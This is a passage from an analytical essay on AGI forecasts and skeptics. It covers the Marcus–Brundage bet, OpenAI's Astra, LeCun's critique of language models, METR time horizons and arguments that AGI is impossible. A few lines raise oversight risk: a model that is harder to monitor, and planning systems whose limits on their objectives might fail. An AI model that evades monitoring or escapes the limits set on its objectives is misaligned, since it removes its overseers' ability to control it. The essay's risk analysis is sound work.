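On 30 December 2024, Marcus bet Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October, that AI systems would not be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Under the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if he loses, and Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice if Marcus wins. At those odds, Brundage would need about a 91% chance of winning to break even on average.

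A panel of judges will decide whether each task is feasible for about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort, even if nobody has tried it. Developers may tailor a system somewhat to a task, but ten completely separate systems would not count. These are the tasks, with the most relevant evidence from 2026 where there is any:

1. Follow a new film, including its plot twists and when to laugh. The results OpenAI highlighted for Astra include no test of this.
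2. Answer questions about a new novel, including what the text only implies. OpenAI highlighted no such test here either.
3. Write short biographies and obituaries of New York Times quality without invented facts. Marcus and the mathematician Daniel Litt found many inventions in AI research reports in early 2025, but those systems are now old.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 come closest, but the task covers nearly every kind of video game, not only small turn-based ones.
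5. Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes Niko Grupen of the legal AI company Harvey, who praised Astra for spotting unsupported assumptions. His remarks come from OpenAI's own announcement and do not mention invented cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description or by working with a non-expert. AI agents have written a working C compiler, a program of far more than 10,000 lines, though not a flawless one. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecast that by the end of 2026 AI would manage about half of software jobs that take people years, provided they were easy to check and needed few new ideas. At 90% reliability the forecast was only hours or days of work.
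7. Write Pulitzer-caliber books, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human help. A much easier test appears in *hurtling through 2026*, a mid-year review of forecasts: from a one-paragraph prompt, produce a text adventure as good as an admired existing one. The AI models that graded the forecast judged it clearly unmet.
8. Write Oscar-caliber screenplays with little or no human help. The text-adventure result suggests that this was also out of reach in mid-2026, before Astra.
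9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries with little or no human help. In *AI #191*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that 58% of Anthropic's staff expected its model Claude to make such a discovery by 2027. That is a forecast by people with a stake in the outcome.
10. Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. In September 2025 the company Math Inc. announced that its agent Gauss had done this for the strong prime number theorem in three weeks, with guidance from mathematicians. To win the task, a system must succeed on 20 out of 20 papers from different fields, though Marcus and Brundage softened the terms to limit how much background mathematics it would have to formalize first.

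The largest claim that bears on the last two tasks is OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI announced that an internal model more capable than Astra had produced the proof and Astra had then formalized and verified it. On 10 September the proof was still awaiting independent scrutiny. A proof-checking program can confirm that every step follows, but mathematicians must also confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. Even a correct proof would not settle task 10, which requires a system to handle proofs that other people wrote.

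*2025 in AI predictions* records Marcus's forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks on the list by the end of 2025. On 3 September 2026 he wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them. Three days later he estimated that Astra might meet one or two, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*.

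The man who made these judgements has a stake in the bet. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, separately told Roytburg that AI had "absolutely" not achieved AGI by this kind of standard, but he did not score the tasks one by one. His example was a playlist transfer that took three hours of supervision, and he had used GPT-5.6, not Astra. The public evidence that AI can do the tasks is strongest for games, code and formal proofs, but even there it does not fully meet the wording of the tasks. AI could still succeed, since the judges will ask what is feasible and some of the tasks have had little testing.

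### A vindication with an open question

Marcus called Astra impressive and accepted reports that it was a genuine advance. He found it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI product built symbolic world models. He was referring to Astra's shorthand notes on the ARC-AGI-3 games, which included the positions and lengths of moving parts. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* adds that Astra wrote its own Python libraries during play. Such programs avoid the even-number problem, because an instruction to return *x* works for any *x*.

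Earlier failures also suggest that world models matter. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 attempts by two models that scored below 1%. A common failure was misunderstanding the game as a whole, even when the model understood the local effect of an action.

Marcus predicted part of this. He had campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, and a year before Astra he wrote that Amazon and Google DeepMind were turning to hybrids and that even OpenAI seemed to be doing so to some extent (quoted in Simanaitis, 2025). But in February 2025 he also said that extra reasoning time would probably not rescue generative AI, and that companies following "essentially the same playbook" were not solving its core problems. One of those companies then produced Astra, so his claim that AI needs symbols was more accurate than his forecast of which companies would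 succeed.

It is also unclear how much Astra resembles the hybrids Marcus proposed, and he complained that outsiders know little about how it works. AlphaGeometry has a separate symbolic program that enforces the rules, whereas Astra's notes are text that a neural network writes and then interprets. If any model that writes notes or code counts as neurosymbolic, many earlier LLMs would qualify too, and calling Astra neurosymbolic would do little to vindicate Marcus.

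Marcus considers the key question to be how robust Astra's ability is. He expected Astra to do best where answers are easy to check and to have many problems with open-ended work. OpenAI's own figures, as listed by AGI Society, loosely fit this expectation. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. However, the benchmarks differ in difficulty, so the gaps are weak evidence. Marcus called his verdict very tentative and noted that skeptics had not received early access. He was also concerned that Astra seemed harder to monitor than earlier models, which he considers a bad combination with greater capability.

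### The charge of shifting standards

On 6 September Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. According to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026), Marcus replied that Huang had muddied the debate by not defining the term, and that Astra fell short of the conventional definitions. He also pointed to the ten tasks. The consultancy Forrester accused him of raising the standard towards superintelligence, saying that he had helped to write a definition of AGI and then switched to a list with several tasks beyond that level. By its own August 2025 definition, Forrester judged that AGI had arrived but was "just barely competent".

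Marcus and Brundage fixed the list in 2024, using criteria that Marcus had published earlier, so he did not invent it in response to Astra. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, an early 2026 essay by Marcus, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro, argues that other people have weakened the term "AGI". According to the essay, the term originally meant flexible competence across unfamiliar tasks, but some now use it for high benchmark scores or for the ability to do much of the economy's work.

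Forrester's complaint is still a fair objection to how Marcus used the list. The definition Marcus helped to write refers to a well-educated adult, and very few well-educated adults could write an Oscar-caliber screenplay or make a Nobel-caliber discovery. Marcus and Brundage classed four tasks as ordinary adult abilities, two as expert ones and four as the limit of what the most proficient people can do, so Brundage can't win unless AI does at least two of the hardest four. The two men agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of general intelligence, but a system with fewer might still have it. A list that matched the definition would keep the four ordinary tasks and drop the prize-caliber ones. When Astra came out, Marcus knew of no AI that had done any of the four ordinary tasks either.

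## LeCun's case that language models are the wrong route

Like Marcus, Yann LeCun thinks that scaling up language models will not produce human-level AI, though he mocked Marcus in 2022 for writing that deep learning was hitting a wall. Marcus wants to add explicit symbols to neural networks, while LeCun wants a different kind of neural network that learns how the world works mainly from observation. LeCun won the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science, for his work on neural networks, and was for years Meta's chief AI scientist. In November 2025 he left to found AMI Labs, a company built on his alternative, so he now has a financial stake in the question.

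LeCun criticizes autoregressive LLMs, which produce one token at a time and add each token to their input before producing the next. He argues that text contains too little information about the physical world, that the models' errors accumulate, and that they do not plan by predicting the results of their actions.

### Training text and a child's eyesight

LeCun supports the first argument with a calculation he gave on the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024 (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). Developers train an LLM on about 10^13 tokens of text, which is 2 × 10^13 bytes at roughly two bytes per token. A person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to read that much. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. If the optic nerve carries 20 million bytes per second, the child has taken in about 10^15 bytes by sight, some 50 times as much as the LLM.

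That gap has since closed. In *AI for the Real World*, a later interview with Gamble, LeCun assumed one byte per second for each nerve fibre and about a million fibres per eye. This gives two million bytes per second and about 10^14 bytes in four years, which he called roughly the size of the text used to train a modern LLM. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* checked his earlier figure and found a rate consistent with the lower one, adding that the real information content was probably far smaller still. Training sets have also grown, to around 30 trillion words according to The Decoder.

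Since language models and children now take in similar amounts of data, LeCun's argument has to rest on what the data contain. Children see thousands of objects fall, roll and break, while writers seldom describe such things because readers already know them. He also points to how quickly people learn physical skills. A 17-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours, and a ten-year-old can learn to clear a table and fill a dishwasher almost at once.

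Fridman objected that language is already compressed. Successive moments of vision are nearly identical, whereas one sentence can sum up years of observation. People who are blind from birth also grow up intelligent without any of the visual data in the calculation, though they still learn by touching and moving things. LeCun answered that intelligence has to be grounded in some reality, but allowed that it could be a simulated one.

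That concession matters for today's agents because developers train them partly by letting them act inside computer systems, where a command works or returns an error. Agents learn little about cups and tables from this training, but a hacking agent would operate in the same setting. LeCun also told Gamble that LLMs work well for coding and mathematics because reasoning in those fields consists of manipulating symbols. An LLM that never understood a kitchen could still be superhuman at hacking, which would meet Carlsmith's capability condition.

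### How errors compound

LeCun presented the second argument on a slide in his MIT talk *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2023). If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. When *e* is 1%, a 100-token answer has about a 37% chance of being correct (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37).

| Error rate per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | Length with a 50% chance |
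|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | almost 0 | 69 tokens |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% | 693 tokens |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 6,931 tokens |

LeCun concluded that autoregressive LLMs were "doomed" and that nobody could fix the problem without a major redesign. He accepted that training could reduce *e* but not that it could remove the problem.

Even if its assumptions hold, the formula sets no fixed limit on length. If developers cut the error rate to a tenth, the model can write ten times as much with the same chance of success. For an agent that writes 100,000 tokens during a task and succeeds half the time, the formula implies an error rate of about one in 144,000. That seems too low for a system that still makes obvious mistakes, so many of those mistakes probably do not ruin the result.

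Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions its assumptions. The formula holds only if the error rate stays constant, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from a mistake. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun called independence a strong assumption in the 2024 interview.

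Allowing for recovery from errors changes the result most. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step and, once wrong, a 10% chance at each step of correcting the mistake. Over a long answer it will be on track 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01) = 91% of the time, however long the answer gets. Without recovery, its chance of still being on track after 1,000 steps would be 0.004%.

Programming agents can recover from mistakes repeatedly by running their code, reading the error message and trying again. In formal mathematics, a proof checker can reject a wrong step before the model builds on it. If a model gets a step wrong 10% of the time, and its attempts are independent, the chance that ten attempts all fail is one in ten billion. But the agent needs feedback that reveals the mistake, and it needs to be able to undo what it did, which is impossible if, for example, it has deleted the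 only copy of a database.

### METR's time horizons

The best-known evidence on whether agents can sustain long tasks comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to estimate the time instead. It then gives an agent six attempts at each task and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success.

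A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people when they succeed. An agent with a two-hour horizon also may not be able to do every two-hour job, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have answers that a program can score, and the people who set the times were new to the task, like a newly hired contractor.

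GPT-2, released in 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds, and o3 reached nearly two hours in 2025, according to the *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*. METR first estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. After METR revised the tasks in January 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, compared with about threefold a year before 2024.

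By May 2026 the models were almost too capable for the test to measure, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. When a model completes almost every task, there are too few failures to show where its limit lies. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already very imprecise. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts it at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 60.6 hours.

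METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes capabilities as also "getting harder to measure". METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reported that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were still doubling about every 3.6 months. The one-week figure is less certain than the earlier ones because METR had only estimates of how long people would need for the added tasks.

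Other results in the same update are more favourable to LeCun's case. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task gives the agent an error message when it makes a mistake. These results fit the idea that agents overcome compounding errors only where they can check their work, although a model could also fail at these tasks because it has poor judgement.

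Naam adds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that internal data from OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work than METR's chart suggests. At an 80% success rate, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

### A constant rate of failure

METR's data also allow a more direct test of compounding. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. If *h* is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is 2^(−*t*/*h*). This chance is 80% when *t* = 0.32*h*, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. Ord found that this model fit METR's early results well.

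It fits the newer models less well. The table uses figures that Metavert took from METR's data, all from the same set of tasks:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by a constant failure rate | 80% horizon estimated by METR (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 95 min | 49 min (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 114 min | 66 min (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 232 min | 70 min (27–170) |

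METR's figures are between a tenth and a fifth of the 50% horizon, rather than the predicted third. On METR's previous set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had horizons of 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes, a ratio of about a tenth. The margins of error are wide, and the prediction falls within them for two of the three models in the table, but all of the figures are lower than predicted.

A low 80% horizon is a problem for anyone who needs reliable agents, but it counts against LeCun's compounding argument because it means that success falls off more gradually with task length than a constant failure rate implies. At a constant failure rate, Claude Opus 4.5 would have a 25% chance of success on a task twice as long as its 50% horizon. A logistic curve through METR's 50% and 80% figures gives about 37%.

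METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If random slips caused the failures, each attempt would be close to a coin toss, and six attempts at a task would all go the same way only about 3% of the time. GPT-5 evidently lacked the ability to do some tasks and had no trouble with others of similar length. LeCun's broader complaint, that LLMs lack certain abilities altogether, fits this pattern better than his formula does.

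### Planning by imagining the results

LeCun's third argument is that LLMs lack some human abilities, such as imagining what an action will do before taking it. He says people do this when they build something out of wood. An LLM produces one word after another, much as a distracted person answers an easy question without thinking. It also spends a fixed amount of computation on each token, however hard the question is.

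Reasoning models weaken this last point, because they can use more computation on a hard problem by writing more tokens. LeCun replies that such chains of thought are a very inefficient way to approach real reasoning, which he regards as a search through possible actions using an internal model of the world. This is a weaker claim than saying that the models cannot reason, and there is evidence for it. Astra's runs on ARC-AGI-3 cost many times what the human testers were paid.

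In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), he proposed a system that would plan explicitly. It has separate modules for perception, memory, predicting the world, judging outcomes and choosing actions, and another that configures the rest for the task at hand. The planning loop works like this:

1. The perception module turns what the sensors receive, *x*, into a summary of the current state of the world, *s*[0] = Enc(*x*).
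2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions *a*[0], *a*[1] and so on.
3. The world model predicts the state that each action would lead to, *s*[*t* + 1] = Pred(*s*[*t*], *a*[*t*]).
4. The cost module gives each predicted state a number *C*(*s*[*t*]), which is high for bad states, and adds the numbers up.
5. The actor changes the actions to lower the total and repeats the prediction until it finds a good plan.
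6. The system carries out the first action or two, looks at the world again and makes a new plan.

Suppose a robot has to carry a full cup of coffee across a table. It predicts that moving fast would bring a penalty of 1 for time and 5 for spilled coffee, and that moving slowly would bring a penalty of 3 for time and none for spills. It moves slowly, although it has never spilled a cup, because its model predicted the spill. Engineers have long used this method, called model-predictive control, with equations they wrote themselves. LeCun wants the system to learn the world model from observation instead.

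Long plans need several levels of detail. In LeCun's example, a professor in New York who wants to get to Paris plans at the top level to reach the airport, at the next level to find a taxi, and at the lowest to walk down to the street, rather than planning the whole trip as a series of muscle movements. In 2022 LeCun called planning at several levels "largely unsolved" and described the configuring module as the most mysterious part of his proposal.

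### Predicting what matters instead of every pixel

The hardest part is learning the world model. An LLM deals with uncertainty by giving a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. LeCun and his colleagues spent about ten years trying to predict video in full detail, and he calls the effort a complete failure. If a camera turns to show more of a room, a system might predict a wall, but not the painting on it or the texture of the carpet.

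His solution is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder network turns the part of the video already seen into a short numerical summary, called a representation. An encoder does the same for the next part, and another network, the predictor, tries to predict the later summary from the earlier one. Training rewards accurate prediction, so the encoder tends to leave out the carpet's texture and keep what is predictable, such as the position of a moving ball. When the system plans, the predictor also receives the action under consideration.

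If the encoder gave every video the same summary, the predictions would be perfect but useless. JEPA systems are therefore also trained to keep as much information in the summaries as possible.

The largest published example is V-JEPA 2, which LeCun's group at Meta released in June 2025. According to the paper's summary, reproduced in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, the researchers trained the system on more than a million hours of internet video, then on less than 62 hours of video from robots. It could then make robot arms in two laboratories pick up and place objects, without any training data from those laboratories. That is impressive for so little robot data, but the task is far simpler than clearing a table. Later systems have mostly been smaller and faster. JEPA Wiki's *World Models and Planning* lists LeWorldModel (2026), which has only 15 million parameters and plans 48 times faster,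 and another system that represents scenes as separate objects and uses 1% of the usual tokens.

AMI Labs aims to build general models for running physical systems such as factories, robots and medical devices. It has raised more than $1 billion, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). That shows investors find the idea plausible, but not that it works. No published JEPA result comes close to human-level planning, and LLM-based agents are far ahead on computer tasks.

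Other companies are building world models, often by methods LeCun rejects. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates, frame by frame, worlds that a user can move around in. The robot maker 1X uses a video model to predict what should happen next and a second model to turn that prediction into movements. Their work supports LeCun's view that robots need to predict the world, but not his claim that predicting images is a dead end.

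### Robots and driverless cars

In January 2026 LeCun said that AI systems could pass the bar exam and write code but could not deal with the real world, and that this was why there were no domestic robots or level-five self-driving cars (Kahn 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). A level-five car could drive itself anywhere a person could. Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, but only within set areas, which puts them at level four. LeCun is right that no level-five cars exist, but level five is a demanding standard, and driverless cars have made more progress than his wording suggests.

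The absence of household robots is also weaker evidence than it seems. A robot needs durable hands, a reasonable price and a very low risk of hurting anyone, and better understanding would not supply all of these. The shortage of training data is a more direct problem. An LLM can learn from existing text, but the best robot data come from skilled operators steering real machines and are slow to collect. Companies have begun to look for other sources. According to Gamble, Generalist trained its models on about 500,000 hours of data from devices that people wore during everyday tasks.

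That number partly supports LeCun. Even if Generalist's robots become good at housework, they will have needed the equivalent of 57 years of continuous recording, while a child needs a few demonstrations. His claim that current methods learn physical skills inefficiently is better supported than his claim that they cannot learn them at all.

### Which systems he rules out, and until when

LeCun's argument is strongest against an LLM that has learned only from text and answers without tools or extended reasoning. Few researchers now expect such a system to reach human-level AI. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that current models were "nowhere near" human-level AI and that one or two more breakthroughs might be needed. He still gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving within the decade.

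LeCun's record on agents built around LLMs is poor. In 2022 he wrote that giving such models a goal as they run was "essentially impossible", yet people now do this whenever they assign an agent a task. His 2023 slides listed mathematics and tool use among what LLMs were not good for, but he now names mathematics as one of their two strengths. Developers added reinforcement learning, tools and ways to check the work without making the redesign he thought necessary, and the agents still produce one token at a time.

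He has not changed his view of agents in general. At Brown University in April 2026 he said almost none of them could predict the outcome of their actions, and he told Gamble that LLMs were "completely incapable" of it. Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 is hard to reconcile with the claim about LLMs, because learning unfamiliar games in so few actions would be very difficult without some ability to predict what a move would do. But the games use a small grid and simple rules, so this success does not show that Astra could predict events in a factory or a kitchen.

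LeCun is not skeptical about AI in general. In 2023 he said there was "no question" that machines would eventually surpass people in every domain, and he expected human-level AI to take "years to decades". In April 2026 he said that, at the very best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path towards human-level AI. Most recently, in a talk in Paris on 16 September 2026, he said that an intelligence superior to ours would probably emerge, but not in the next three years (Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine*, 2026).

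None of these dates conflicts with Carlsmith's 2070 deadline. LeCun's design would fit Carlsmith's description of a dangerous system better than a plain LLM does, since it would pursue objectives by planning with a model of the world. LeCun expects built-in limits on its objectives to keep it obedient, but if they don't, the success of his research would increase the risk he dismisses.

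## Whether general intelligence in a machine is possible or well defined

Chollet and LeCun reject the present route to AGI but expect another one to succeed. Other researchers argue that no computer will ever have general intelligence, or that no realistic amount of machine learning could produce it. LeCun also argues that "general intelligence" is a confused idea even when applied to humans.

### Minds as systems that mathematics cannot model

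Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* condenses their case into four steps:

1. To build AGI, engineers would have to emulate in software the kind of system that produces human-level intelligence.
2. Human-level intelligence comes from a complex dynamic system.
3. Nobody can model a complex system mathematically in a way that lets a computer emulate it.
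4. AGI on a computer is therefore impossible.

"Complex" has a technical meaning here. A complex system has a steady supply of energy and so never settles into equilibrium. Its boundary with its surroundings keeps changing, and small differences at the start can lead to large ones later. Simon (2023), in a review of the book, counts seven such features. A jet engine is complicated but not complex in this sense, because engineers can write down equations for how it behaves.

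In their October 2026 restatement, *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith rely mainly on the concept of ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one long history equals the average across many parallel histories. Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 each round, with equal odds. Average wealth across many players grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05. But a typical player wins about as often as he loses, and one win and one loss together multiply his wealth by 0.9. If everyone starts with $100, the expected average after 100 rounds is about $13,150, while the typical player has about 50 cents.

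Machine learning relies on averages over past data. A trained network should do well on new cases if they come from the same probability distribution as the training cases. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and its surroundings are non-ergodic and keep producing cases from a different distribution, so a low error rate in training does not guarantee a low error rate on future cases.

However, the gamble is also non-ergodic, and a few lines of arithmetic describe it completely. Landgrebe and Smith accept that such a simple example does not carry over to real complex systems, so their argument depends on complexity. People live in the same changing world, and Landgrebe and Smith write that the brain responds adequately to it without any preparation, an ability they call intelligence. Since the brain manages without a complete mathematical model of its surroundings, it is unclear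 why a machine would need one.

Critics have also attacked the third step. Simon points out that scientists cannot solve the equations of most complex systems exactly, so they use approximations. Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that no approximation could ever be good enough for intelligence, which is a far more ambitious claim. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, concludes that Landgrebe and Smith have shown only a practical impossibility with current mathematical techniques.

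Landgrebe and Smith give little weight to rising benchmark scores. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test. Its staff had audited 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some of the flawed problems rejected correct solutions, so scores understated models' ability, but models could also reproduce some reference solutions from memory, which inflated their scores. Landgrebe and Smith concede that a bad test cannot prove AGI impossible.

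They make one testable prediction, that machines will fail on fresh material that developers cannot train on. They cite Apple's puzzle experiments as early evidence, but those experiments included River Crossing puzzles that had no solution. Astra's success on private ARC-AGI-3 games is some evidence against the prediction, unless its training covered something very similar.

### The brain as an existence proof

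Defenders of AGI usually respond to claims that it is impossible by arguing that general intelligence already exists in the human brain, which is a physical object, so some arrangement of matter can produce it. To argue that a computer could also produce it, they often appeal to the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, which holds that a universal computer could simulate any finite physical system. On this view, a large enough computer could simulate a brain.

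Landgrebe and Smith are materialists. They answer that the principle is an unproven conjecture and that a simulation would need the starting state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles, which nobody can measure. They add that even a perfect copy of one brain would not predict an open environment. This last point is weak, because a machine that did only what one person's brain does would already have human-level intelligence.

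Their point about measurement is a good reason to think that nobody will copy a brain particle by particle. But evolution produced brains without a model of one, and AI developers likewise train networks whose inner workings they cannot fully describe. The brain is therefore good evidence that general intelligence is physically possible, and weaker evidence that a digital computer can have it. It does not show how long the work would take or what it would cost, just as birds showed that heavy objects could fly but not when people would build the first aeroplane.

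### A theorem about learning from human behaviour

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) makes the most precise argument about the computation required. It grants that human thought is a form of computation and that a computer could reproduce it in principle, but claims to prove that nobody can find the right program by machine learning in a realistic amount of time.

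In their proof, a hypothetical engineer, Dr. Ingenia, works under very generous conditions. She can draw as many samples from a distribution *D* as she has time for, where each sample pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. Her data contain no errors. She can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet, and a suitable program is certain to exist. The only limit on the program is that it must fit in her computer's memory.

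She also has an easy target. Let *B* be the set of all possible behaviours and *B*[*s*] the set of human-like ones in situation *s*. Her program *A* has to satisfy

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*[*s*]] ≥ |*B*[*s*]| / |*B*| + ε(*n*),

where *n* is the number of binary digits needed to describe a situation and ε(*n*) is a small margin. If there are 100 possible behaviours and five of them are human-like, a random choice succeeds 5% of the time, and Ingenia has to do only slightly better. She doesn't even have to succeed every time she tries.

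According to the theorem, this problem is intractable, meaning that no method can solve it in a time that grows only as a fixed power of *n*. For *n* = 100, *n*^3 steps is a million, while 2^*n* steps is about 10^30. Like most results of this kind, the theorem depends on the widely believed but unproven assumption that certain hard problems have no fast solution.

The proof works by contradiction:

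1. It starts from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies samples of binary strings, each with a label of 0 or 1, and promises that either a small, fast program predicts every label or no small program does noticeably better than guessing. An earlier theorem by Shuichi Hirahara shows that telling the two cases apart is intractable.
2. Suppose that Ingenia had a fast learning method. Give it the samples as if they were situations and behaviours.
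3. Test the resulting program on new samples, and repeat the process enough times to make bad luck unlikely.
4. If the best program beats guessing, a perfect program exists. If not, none does. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's theorem, so Ingenia cannot have a fast method.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, and that current systems are "decoys". Van Rooij went further in public and called AGI "impossible", according to ScienceBlog's *Team claims human-level AI is impossible — ever*.

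### What the proof assumes about the data

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) argues that *D* changes meaning between the main text, where it is the distribution of human behaviour, and the proof, where it can be any distribution that a computer can sample from efficiently. A method that learns human behaviour quickly might be useless on the artificial data of Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case step 4 fails.

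He shows the problem by replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with "labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known image collection. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof implies that no machine can learn to label those photographs in a reasonable time, but neural networks have done this since 2012. The same argument would even rule out learning to separate dark images from bright ones.

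Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. Chess players make legal moves, and writers mostly follow grammar. A learning method can exploit such regularities if it has the right inductive bias, meaning that its design favours the right kind of pattern. Networks built to detect local patterns, for example, learn to recognize photographs much more easily than a blind search would. To repair the proof, van Rooij and colleagues would have to define human behaviour mathematically and show that no inductive bias makes it easy enough to learn. They might instead look for some part of human behaviour that machines cannot learn, such as carrying out arbitrary algorithms. Guerzhoy doubts that people can do this in their heads, and notes that if they use pen and paper, the written steps would make the learner's task easier.

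Guerzhoy's objection succeeds. The theorem then shows only that no fast method can learn every pattern that looks learnable, which computer scientists already knew. Language models also choose words that a person might plausibly write next far more often than chance. That is hard to reconcile with the claim by van Rooij and colleagues that existing systems fail even Ingenia's low standard, although success at one problem size cannot strictly refute a theorem about how the required computation grows. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that AGI is feasible, and nobody has proved that human behaviour has enough structure to be learned with a practical amount of computation.

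### LeCun's quarrel with the word "general"

In December 2025 LeCun called general intelligence "complete BS". Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that brains are "extremely general", as The Decoder reported. Hassabis meant that a brain, like an idealized computer, could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. LeCun answered that he objected to people using "general" to mean "human level", "because humans are extremely specialised", as quoted in Crypto India Magazine's *Demis Hassabis and Yann LeCun Clash Over Whether AI Can Achieve Human-Level*.

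Two months later, he and three co-authors developed the point in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that people seem general to themselves only because they cannot see what they are unable to do. Magnus Carlsen is perhaps the best human chess player ever, but he is bad at chess compared with a program that is not especially hard to write. Evolution made people good at moving around, planning and recognizing things, and they mistake these abilities for the whole of intelligence.

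Goldfeder and colleagues add that real brains have little time and memory, so the theoretical power Hassabis describes makes little difference. For example, twenty on-off switches have about a million possible settings. Nearly every rule that gives a yes or no for each setting is just a list of a million unrelated answers, which no one could learn quickly.

Hassabis and LeCun disagree less than their tone suggests. Hassabis accepts that any finite system has practical limits, and LeCun accepts that people can learn a wide range of useful skills. A machine that could learn the same range would still be AGI in the sense relevant to most forecasts, even if "general" is the wrong word.

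Goldfeder and colleagues propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" as a replacement, meaning a system that can adapt to exceed people at anything people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people cannot. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills, which is close to Chollet's approach except that they reject human performance as the standard. They criticize OpenAI's definition because testing it would require an ever-growing list of tasks, but "anything people can do" has much the same problem. They also leave "useful" undefined. Their target is more demanding than AGI, and a system that reached it would be at least as worrying.

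### What a no-free-lunch theorem rules out

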